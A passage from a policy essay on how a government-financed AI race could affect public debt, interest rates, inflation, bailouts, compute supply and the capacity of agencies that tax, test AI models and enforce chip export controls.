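Market interest rates are also much lower than Maresca's 12 percent. In 2026 the Treasury sold 30-year bonds at 5.046 percent, the highest rate at such an auction since 2007 (Grant's Interest Rate Observer, 2026). The real rate, after subtracting expected inflation, would be lower still.

Bond yields have fallen when AI improved, rather than rising as predicted. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied Treasury yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

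In the simplest model, this would mean each release made investors expect slightly slower growth or a slightly lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations that are consistent with faster growth. The gains might go to rich households that save most of them, or investors might think that growth will make government debt safer. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. They also cite later work by Maresca in which good news about AI shifts wealth away from the people who buy safe bonds, and lowers yields.

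The belief that AI will change everything has not so far made it expensive for the US government to borrow. The more immediate pressure on interest rates comes from companies borrowing to build data centres. In *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, published by the Dallas Fed, De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) expect this borrowing to be large and persistent, and to add to the long-term debt investors must absorb. Government borrowing would replace some of that debt if the state took over the companies' projects, but would add to it if the state built a second set of data centres.

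### Would AI growth pay the debt?

The economy would have to grow very fast to fund the race without raising the debt ratio. On the podcast's figures, it has to grow by 4 percent a year just to hold the ratio at 100 percent. An Apollo-sized programme raises the required rate to 4.8 percent, and the programmes of 3 and 10 percent of GDP raise it to 7 and 14 percent. Natasha Sarin of the Yale Budget Lab, the podcast's guest, said economists moderately forecast that AI would raise productivity growth from about 1.8 to 2.5 percent a year. Only very optimistic technologists expected economic growth above 4 percent.

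The government would benefit from growth only if spending rose more slowly than revenue. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled this for the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. Their model divides the economy into public services, such as health care and education, and everything else. In both parts, AI lets capital take over tasks from workers.

Automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, and European governments tax capital income less than labour income. In the model, the average tax is 37 percent on labour income and 19.6 percent on capital income, so each €100 that moves from wages to profits costs the treasury about €17. Automation also raises wages in the model, which makes nurses and teachers more expensive to employ.

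In the main scenario, capital takes over another 5 percent of tasks in the private economy and 2.5 percent in public services. The effect on the budget depends on how governments respond.

| | Services grow with demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Effect of spending on the deficit (points) | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Effect of the tax base on the deficit (points) | +0.79 | +0.91 |
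| Change in primary deficit (% of output) | +0.87 | −1.54 |

Even though tax revenue rises, the deficit grows if governments provide the extra health care and education that richer citizens want, but shrinks if they provide only what they did before. Bastani and colleagues found the same result in scenarios from one-fifth to twice the size of their main one. In the main scenario, governments could expand services by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent.

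These results leave out interest on the debt and any rise in unemployment. They also assume that pensions and other cash benefits grow with the economy. If governments instead tied benefits to prices or wages, the savings could outweigh the losses. If foreigners owned the new capital, however, the budget would deteriorate even with services fixed, because much of the income would not be taxed domestically. Countries that bought their AI from the winner of a race might be in this position.

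The more optimistic case comes from the United States. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron use the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb to estimate that if productivity growth were a tenth of a percentage point lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect, because revenue rises slightly faster than the economy as people move into higher tax brackets, while the cost of Medicare depends mostly on how many people turn 65.

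They calculated that half a point of extra growth a year would leave the debt at about 124 percent of GDP in 2055 instead of 172 percent. That 48-point difference is about what the largest five-year programme would add. AI could therefore pay for even a very expensive race if it raised growth by half a point for 30 years, interest didn't outpace growth and nobody spent the money on anything else.

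The last condition is the hardest to believe. Kung and colleagues point out that Congress used up the surpluses of the late 1990s with tax cuts in 2001 and 2003. Their forecast relies on rules of thumb under which most spending doesn't rise with growth, so it resembles the case in which Bastani and colleagues hold services fixed. Voters who had become richer might well demand that spending rise with growth.

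The projected near-term gain is small. *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove 2026) reports the Penn Wharton Budget Model's preliminary estimate that AI could reduce US deficits by $400 billion by 2035, less than a third of the cost of five years of spending at the Apollo rate. This estimate would be too low if AI progressed much faster, but the government would still have to pay its suppliers before any extra growth arrived.

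### Victory or ruin

A winner-take-all race might make a government stop caring about its future debts. Suppose it expects that within five years it will either win and have rapid growth that makes its debts easy to repay, or lose and cease to exist. It may conclude that it can ignore inflation in ten years' time.

But the government has to borrow from people who can work out the same odds. A lender who would accept 3 percent a year on a safe five-year loan wants $116 back for every $100. If there is an even chance that the lender will get nothing, the government has to promise $232, or 18.3 percent a year. The table also gives the rate for smaller risks, and the cost of the extra interest once debt equal to GDP has been refinanced.

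| Chance of ruin within five years | Interest rate lenders ask | Extra interest (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | – |
| 10% | 5.2% | 2.2 |
| 25% | 9.1% | 6.1 |
| 50% | 18.3% | 15.3 |

Even a 10 percent chance of ruin would cost the government more in interest than two Apollo programmes. The cost would be similar whether ruin meant that the state defaults or that everyone dies, because lenders would demand higher interest either way. Those who fear a default can put their money somewhere safer. Chow and colleagues argue that people who fear extinction would rather spend their money while they are alive than lend it, even though no other investment is safer.

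Winning the race wouldn't necessarily make the government's debt easier to repay. If lenders expected victory to double everyone's income, including their own, they would value each dollar of repayment less. With σ at 1 in the Ramsey rule, they would value it half as much and ask for twice as many dollars. The government would then owe twice as much out of twice the income, so growth would not lighten the debt. The government would come out ahead only if the gains went mostly to people other than its lenders and it could tax those people.

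Printing money has the same problem. People who fear that the state will fall try to get rid of its currency, as many Chinese did with the gold yuan, which leaves less for inflation to tax. A government is most willing to print when it fears that the state will fall, but printing would raise less if the public shared that fear.

The public may not share a government's belief in the race. Bond yields in 2026 suggest that lenders are much less worried about ruin than some people in the AI industry. A government that believed in the race could therefore borrow cheaply and would have little reason to print money. The danger would come if lenders changed their minds after the government had borrowed a great deal, much of it in short-term bills.

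Lenders can change their minds quickly. When British finance minister Kwasi Kwarteng announced £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts in September 2022, yields on government bonds rose while he was still speaking. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, attributes the rise to fears that the government's finances were unsustainable. He reports that US Treasury bonds now also fall in price on bad fiscal news, and that investors pay less for their safety than they used to. He wants the Fed to stay out of the bond market except in narrowly defined circumstances, so that Congress can see from bond prices how much more it can afford to borrow.

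A government that thought it was fighting for survival might order banks to hold its debt, stop savers from moving money abroad and have the central bank fix the interest rate, as the Fed did in 1942. Lenders' opinions matter much less if they have no choice. The argument that existential stakes lead to inflation is therefore strongest for a state that can impose these controls, and for as long as they work.

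### Rescuing AI companies

A government could also end up paying for a race that it had left to companies. A promise to rescue a firm is a contingent liability, a bill that the government pays only if the firm gets into trouble. The promise costs nothing while business is good, and governments often leave it unstated.

The US government would have strong reasons to step in. Belfield notes that the technology sector makes up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and thinks no US government would want to cause a crash in it. If the government believed the race was winner-take-all, letting a leading AI company fail might also look like surrender.

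Suppose lenders outside the technology companies provide $1.5 trillion for AI infrastructure, about half of what Morgan Stanley projects will be spent through 2028. If they lost 40 percent and the government covered the whole loss, it would pay $600 billion, or almost 2 percent of GDP. The direct cost would probably be lower, since some lenders are foreign and the largest technology companies could absorb some losses. The indirect cost could be greater, because a collapse in AI investment might cause a recession, which would reduce tax revenue and increase spending on the unemployed.

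A rescue would also add to existing borrowing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* discusses whether investors will buy enough bonds to cover a deficit of almost $2 trillion a year without asking for higher yields. In a crisis, investors might rush into Treasury bonds for safety, which would make the rescue cheap to finance. They might be less willing to buy them if they blamed the government's finances for the crisis.

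Other countries have taken on larger risks relative to their economies. According to the credit-rating company Moody's, as reported by Bove, China's state-owned grid companies plan to spend 5 trillion yuan, or 4 percent of GDP, expanding the grid to serve AI and data centres. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has announced an AI project worth 9 percent of the country's GDP. South Korea's new fund, which invests mainly in technologies such as AI and chips, plans to spend 5.7 percent of GDP over five years. Little of this appears as AI spending in government budgets, but Moody's calls the exposure "indirect but potentially material".

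These amounts resemble the debts that Israel took on when it guaranteed its banks' shares in 1983. A single rescue on this scale would not force a solvent state to print money. It could do more harm to a state that already had large deficits and nervous lenders.

### What money can't buy quickly

A government might struggle to spend 10 percent of GDP a year on AI even if it could borrow the money. Berg and Ho estimated that the chips available to a national project by the end of 2027 would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They cite an earlier Epoch study, which found that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts take about five years to build.

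They still thought a determined government could find the power. Companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027, and the government could give the project priority or take electricity from existing plants nearby. Chips were the tighter limit. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips, could cut off supplies just when the government wanted more. Developers also need time for trial runs before they train a much larger model, and extra money does little to speed up those runs.

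When supply can't keep up, extra spending mostly raises prices. Suppose private buyers keep spending $1 trillion a year on compute and suppliers can increase output by only a fifth. If the government adds 3 percent of GDP, the average price rises by more than 60 percent. If it adds 10 percent, the price rises to 3.5 times its original level. The government would get some of this money back by taxing chipmakers' profits, but most of its spending would buy no additional compute.

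Prices would rise most for chips, electricity and the workers who build data centres. General inflation would depend on how the government paid. If it raised taxes, households would spend less, which would free some workers and materials for the project. If it printed money instead, households would keep competing with the project for those workers and materials, which would push up prices more generally.

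These limits make the most expensive race less likely, at least in its first years. They also give the government a reason to stop relying on the market. The Manhattan Project had a priority rating that let its director, Leslie Groves, claim scarce materials ahead of other users. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president a similar power to put government orders first. A state that used such a power would not have to outbid Amazon for chips, so it would spend less, and the companies whose orders were delayed would bear more of the cost.

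## What inflationary finance does to the capacity to govern

A government that claims chips and electricity instead of bidding for them needs officials who know which orders matter and can refuse companies that want exemptions. It needs similar people to collect taxes and test AI models. Governments that paid for emergencies by printing money made such people hard to keep and damaged their own ability to govern in other ways.

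### Six kinds of damage

Lost tax revenue is the easiest effect to calculate. Inflation reduces the real value of taxes paid late (the Olivera-Tanzi effect). This loss becomes severe once prices rise by several percent a month, and it benefits taxpayers who can delay payment, as German businesses could in the early 1920s.

Officials' pay suffers at much lower inflation. If prices rise by 10 percent over a year, a fixed salary buys 9 percent less by the end of it, and if prices double, it buys half as much. Skilled staff can usually find other work, so they are likely to leave first. Those who stay may turn to second incomes or bribes, as many Chinese officials did in the 1940s.

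Governments also hide spending from legislators, who then cannot limit it. Germany used Mefo bills to keep rearmament out of the budget, and Soviet officials hid weapons purchases under a general heading for the economy.

When a central bank loses its independence, it can no longer refuse to lend to the government, and the government loses a source of unwelcome advice. Hitler dismissed most of the Reichsbank's directors within weeks of their warning about the currency. Secrecy and control of the central bank can both do harm while official prices are nearly stable, as they were in Germany in 1939.

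If the government then freezes prices, it needs inspectors and courts to enforce the freeze. The United States sustained a freeze for a few years in the 1940s with broad public support, while Chiang Ching-kuo's police held prices down in Shanghai for 70 days. Every controlled price also gives some official the power to grant an exception.

Finally, people stop believing the government's promises. Austria and Hungary had to accept League of Nations supervision before foreigners would lend to them, and Israeli unions demanded pay rises in advance because earlier governments had broken their word. Regulation relies on promises too, because a company will more readily pay for safety testing if it expects the rules to last and to apply to its competitors.

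### How war has built states

Many historians nevertheless think that war made European states stronger. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared rulers to gangsters running a protection racket. To pay soldiers to fight their rivals, rulers had to find out what people owned, send collectors and suppress local lords who wanted the same revenue. The offices they set up for one war remained in place for the next. Rulers also had reason to protect merchants, because robbing them brought in money only once, while merchants who felt safe could lend and pay taxes every year.

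In Tilly's account, protection is a racket to the extent that the threat is imaginary or results from the government's own activities. If two governments in an AI race fear each other's programmes, both are asking their citizens to pay for protection against a danger they have helped to create.

In *The Origins of State Capacity*, Besley and Persson treat the power to tax as an investment. Citizens in their model can earn a share 1 − τ of their income where the tax office cannot see it, so the government cannot set a tax rate above τ. Raising τ takes inspectors and record-keeping, which the government must pay for in the first of two periods, before it knows how badly it will need money in the second. The value of public spending, α, varies at random, and a greater risk of war makes high values of α more likely.

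Suppose national income is 100 and the government can raise τ, the share of income it can collect in tax, from 10 to 20 percent by spending 4 now. In a war, each unit of tax revenue is worth 3 units of private spending because it helps keep out an invader, so the extra 10 units of revenue bring a net gain of 20. In peace, each unit is worth only 1, so the extra revenue brings no net gain. The investment therefore pays if the chance of war is above 20 percent.

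A government that expects its opponents to take power may also not want to build an efficient tax office, since they could use it against its supporters. This concern is weaker when taxes fund defence, because both sides want to keep an invader out. Besley and Persson conclude that political stability, inclusive institutions and the risk of foreign war all encourage governments to build the capacity to tax.

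The history of income tax supports Besley and Persson's theory. Britain first introduced one in its 1798 budget to pay for war with France, the United States did so in 1861 during the Civil War, and Sweden expanded its own in 1903 to pay for its military. Besley and Persson also find correlations across countries that fit the theory, but they call these results preliminary.

War alone does not seem to be enough to build a state's capacity to tax. Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, report that western European governments collected much more tax per person than China or the Ottoman Empire did in the seventeenth century, and that neither income nor the frequency of war explains the gap. They partly credit Europe's representative assemblies, to which rulers gave up some power in return for taxes and cheaper loans. England and the Netherlands did this most successfully.

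In Besley and Persson's model, the government cannot print money and its capacity to tax never declines. They say allowing for decline would complicate the algebra without changing their main conclusions, which is reasonable for the question they ask. But high inflation can quickly reduce a state's capacity to tax, as experienced inspectors leave and taxpayers learn to delay payment. A government that can print money also has less reason to build a tax office.

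A threat seems to build capacity when a government has time or a working administration to expand, and when it has to win taxpayers' consent. The United States had such an administration in 1942, and Congress had to approve the taxes. Nationalist China had barely begun its income tax when it lost the cities where most likely taxpayers lived. In Germany, inflation undermined Erzberger's tax administration within a few years of its creation.

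An AI race that companies pay for may not strengthen the state. European rulers built tax offices and bargained with assemblies because they needed other people's money. If companies fund the race, the government has less need to do either, but it depends more on the companies. This is an inference from history that nobody appears to have tested.

### The bodies that oversee AI

Several of the American bodies an AI policy would depend on are small or have recently lost experienced staff.

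| Body | Resources | Recent difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, which tests AI models (US) | $10 million a year | No permanent head; stopped publishing its research |
| AI Security Institute, its counterpart (UK) | About $80 million a year | – |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls (US) | $191 million in fiscal 2025 | Dozens of chip investigations nearly stopped in 2025 |
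| Internal Revenue Service (US) | A quarter fewer staff in 2025 | Audit revenue fell by 35 percent |

CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The nine large technology companies spend $10 million on capital projects about every nine minutes. In April 2026 the center's director lost his job within days of starting, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or suppress unwelcome findings, while others think closer ties to the president might bring the center more money.

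A House committee has approved a bill to put the center into law and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was too little. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he proposed $100 million a year and an end to the bill's cap on technical experts, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Inflation would also reduce what this fixed sum can buy. If prices kept rising at October's rate of 3.8 percent a year, $20 million would buy 17 percent less in 2032 than in 2027, and at 10 percent inflation it would buy 38 percent less.

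The center also has to compete with AI companies for staff. Most US civil servants could earn no more than about $195,000 in 2025. That June, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's employees signing bonuses of $100 million, ten times the center's annual budget. Few researchers get such offers, but the government is already at a disadvantage in hiring, and letting inflation erode its salaries would make that worse.

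The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, enforces export controls on AI chips. Insiders allege in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies obstructed investigations. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes findings that dozens of cases about alleged transfers to China nearly stopped in 2025 and that investigators began sending cases to the FBI instead.

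The bureau's work is growing. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a rule announced in November 2026 restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap* that the department now emphasizes enforcement but engages less with industry. Proposed cuts to the bureau's budget have drawn protests from both parties, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

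The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects the taxes that would keep the US government from needing to print money. Its workforce shrank by 25 percent in 2025, according to the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) from TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS. NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that revenue from audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in a year. Audits of partnerships, which the previous administration had made a priority, fell by 76 percent between 2023 and 2025.

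Total enforcement revenue fell by only 5 percent, from $98.7 billion to $93.8 billion. Most of this revenue comes from collecting unpaid balances, which was helped by the IRS resuming automated notices it had paused during the pandemic, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. In Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, Treasury officials said enforcement revenue rose by 12 percent in the first five months of fiscal 2026. But audits can take years, so much of the effect of losing examiners may still be to come.

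The IRS cuts partly reversed an expansion under President Biden. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the remaining headcount is in line with past levels, but that many experienced employees left quickly. The IRS then had to hire more than 2,000 people, as *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* (Cohn, 2026) reports. It can fill the posts much faster than new staff can learn to audit a complicated partnership.

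### Fiscal pressure or policy?

Policy explains most of these difficulties. The IRS cuts made under Elon Musk's efficiency drive were meant to save money, but tax examiners usually bring in more than they cost. If each of the 3,600 examiners who left had cost $150,000 a year, their departure would save $540 million a year. If it caused even a quarter of the $3.5 billion fall in audit revenue, the government lost money. Congress also took back much of the extra enforcement funding, and the rest then ran out. Britain's government, also short of money, announced in October 2024 that it would recruit 5,000 more staff to enforce taxes.

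Fiscal pressure cannot explain CAISSI's small budget either, because the federal deficit is about 200,000 times as large. If the former officials are right about the smuggling cases, political interference stopped them, and a larger budget would not have helped.

Research funding is a less clear case. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that overall federal science funding is due to fall in 2027. The government is choosing AI over other research, but with more revenue it might not have to.

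Belief in a race can weaken oversight even without inflation. Rendall and colleagues warn that trying to reach AGI first could start a race to the bottom on safety rules, and point to the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Inflation would make this worse by reducing officials' real pay, but the United States in 2026 shows that a government can neglect oversight while it can still borrow easily.

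### When the government has money in the race

The Commerce Department tests AI models and polices chip exports, and it also negotiated the government's stake in Intel. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling certain chips to China, which would give the treasury a financial interest in sales that the department had to license. NIST, the parent institute of CAISI, announced in August 2026 that it had also joined a national programme to accelerate AI (NIST 2026).

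Loan guarantees would create a stronger conflict of interest, one that could make even honest officials hesitate to delay a model. Suppose the government guaranteed $100 billion of loans for data centres, and CAISSI found a reason to delay a new model by six months. If the delay raised the chance of default by 5 percentage points, and lenders would lose 40 percent in a default, the expected cost to the treasury would be $2 billion, or 200 times CAISSI's annual budget.

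The government already shares in AI companies' success through corporate tax, so a stake or a guarantee increases an existing conflict of interest. Public involvement could also improve safety. Belfield argues that a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by large companies or a single state. Officials inside such a project might notice problems that an outside inspector would miss.

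Who supervises the project matters more than whether it receives public money. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress decided to split it and give regulation to a separate commission. A testing body for AI would need a head and a budget that the officials running the race could not easily change. A government under fiscal strain would find this independence harder to accept, because it would have more to lose from an unfavourable test.

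### Could AI do the officials' work?

AI might let a smaller administration do the same job. Frank Bisignano, who runs the IRS, told lawmakers in 2026 that technology was helping it choose audits more efficiently. The 2025 figures do not yet show such a gain, because audit revenue fell by 35 percent, more than the 27 percent fall in enforcement and collection staff. But collection revenue rose by 17 percent between 2023 and 2025, which the Journal of Accountancy attributes largely to automated notices, so even ordinary software can do a lot of routine work.

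In June 2025 Britain's Government Digital Service reported that 20,000 civil servants in a trial of Microsoft's Copilot had saved an average of 26 minutes a day, by their own estimates. That is about 6 percent of a working day, far less than the quarter of its staff that the IRS lost. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

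Both trials used tools from 2024, and AI agents in 2026 can do much longer and harder tasks, so the savings could be far larger now, especially in matching tax records or tracing shipments of chips. But taxpayers and smugglers can use the same agents, and the government would buy many of its tools from companies it was supposed to regulate. It would still need experienced people to check the results and defend them in court.

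### Strain and an agreement to slow down

An expensive race should make a joint pause more attractive. In the simplified winner-take-all model used earlier, a government kept to a joint pause only if it thought a catastrophe was more than 2.3 times as bad as winning was good. If racing also costs a tenth of what winning is worth, that threshold falls to about 1.7. Gorbachev's military cuts in the late 1980s had a similar motive.

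A visible fiscal crisis could also make a rival less willing to agree. In Eloranta and Hoffman's account of seventeenth-century wars, the government that ran out of money first had to surrender. A country that expected its opponent to run out soon would have reason to keep racing until then. A government that believed it was close to a decisive victory might spend its last borrowed money on a final effort.

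Hidden spending would make an agreement harder to check. Western analysts spent decades disagreeing about the Soviet defence budget, and AI spending through guarantees, state banks or secret contracts would be similarly hard to estimate. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing tests measure its abilities poorly. But they also think more advanced AI could help countries monitor agreements and make binding commitments.

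Belfield is more hopeful because training the largest models takes huge data centres and specialized chips, and many steps of the supply chain have only one to three suppliers. He describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip fails to answer in time, its owner may be using it for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is computing. The method would be less useful if developers found ways to train powerful models with far less compute or to spread the work across many small sites.

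Such checks need not be expensive. An inspectorate with ten times the British institute's budget would cost about $800 million a year, 0.13 percent of what the nine technology companies spend on capital projects. Finding and keeping qualified inspectors would be harder than funding them. Belfield's inspectors would also compare the chips they found with companies' reports, but smuggled chips might not appear in any report. A country that had failed to investigate smuggling would therefore begin a pause without knowing how many chips its rival had.
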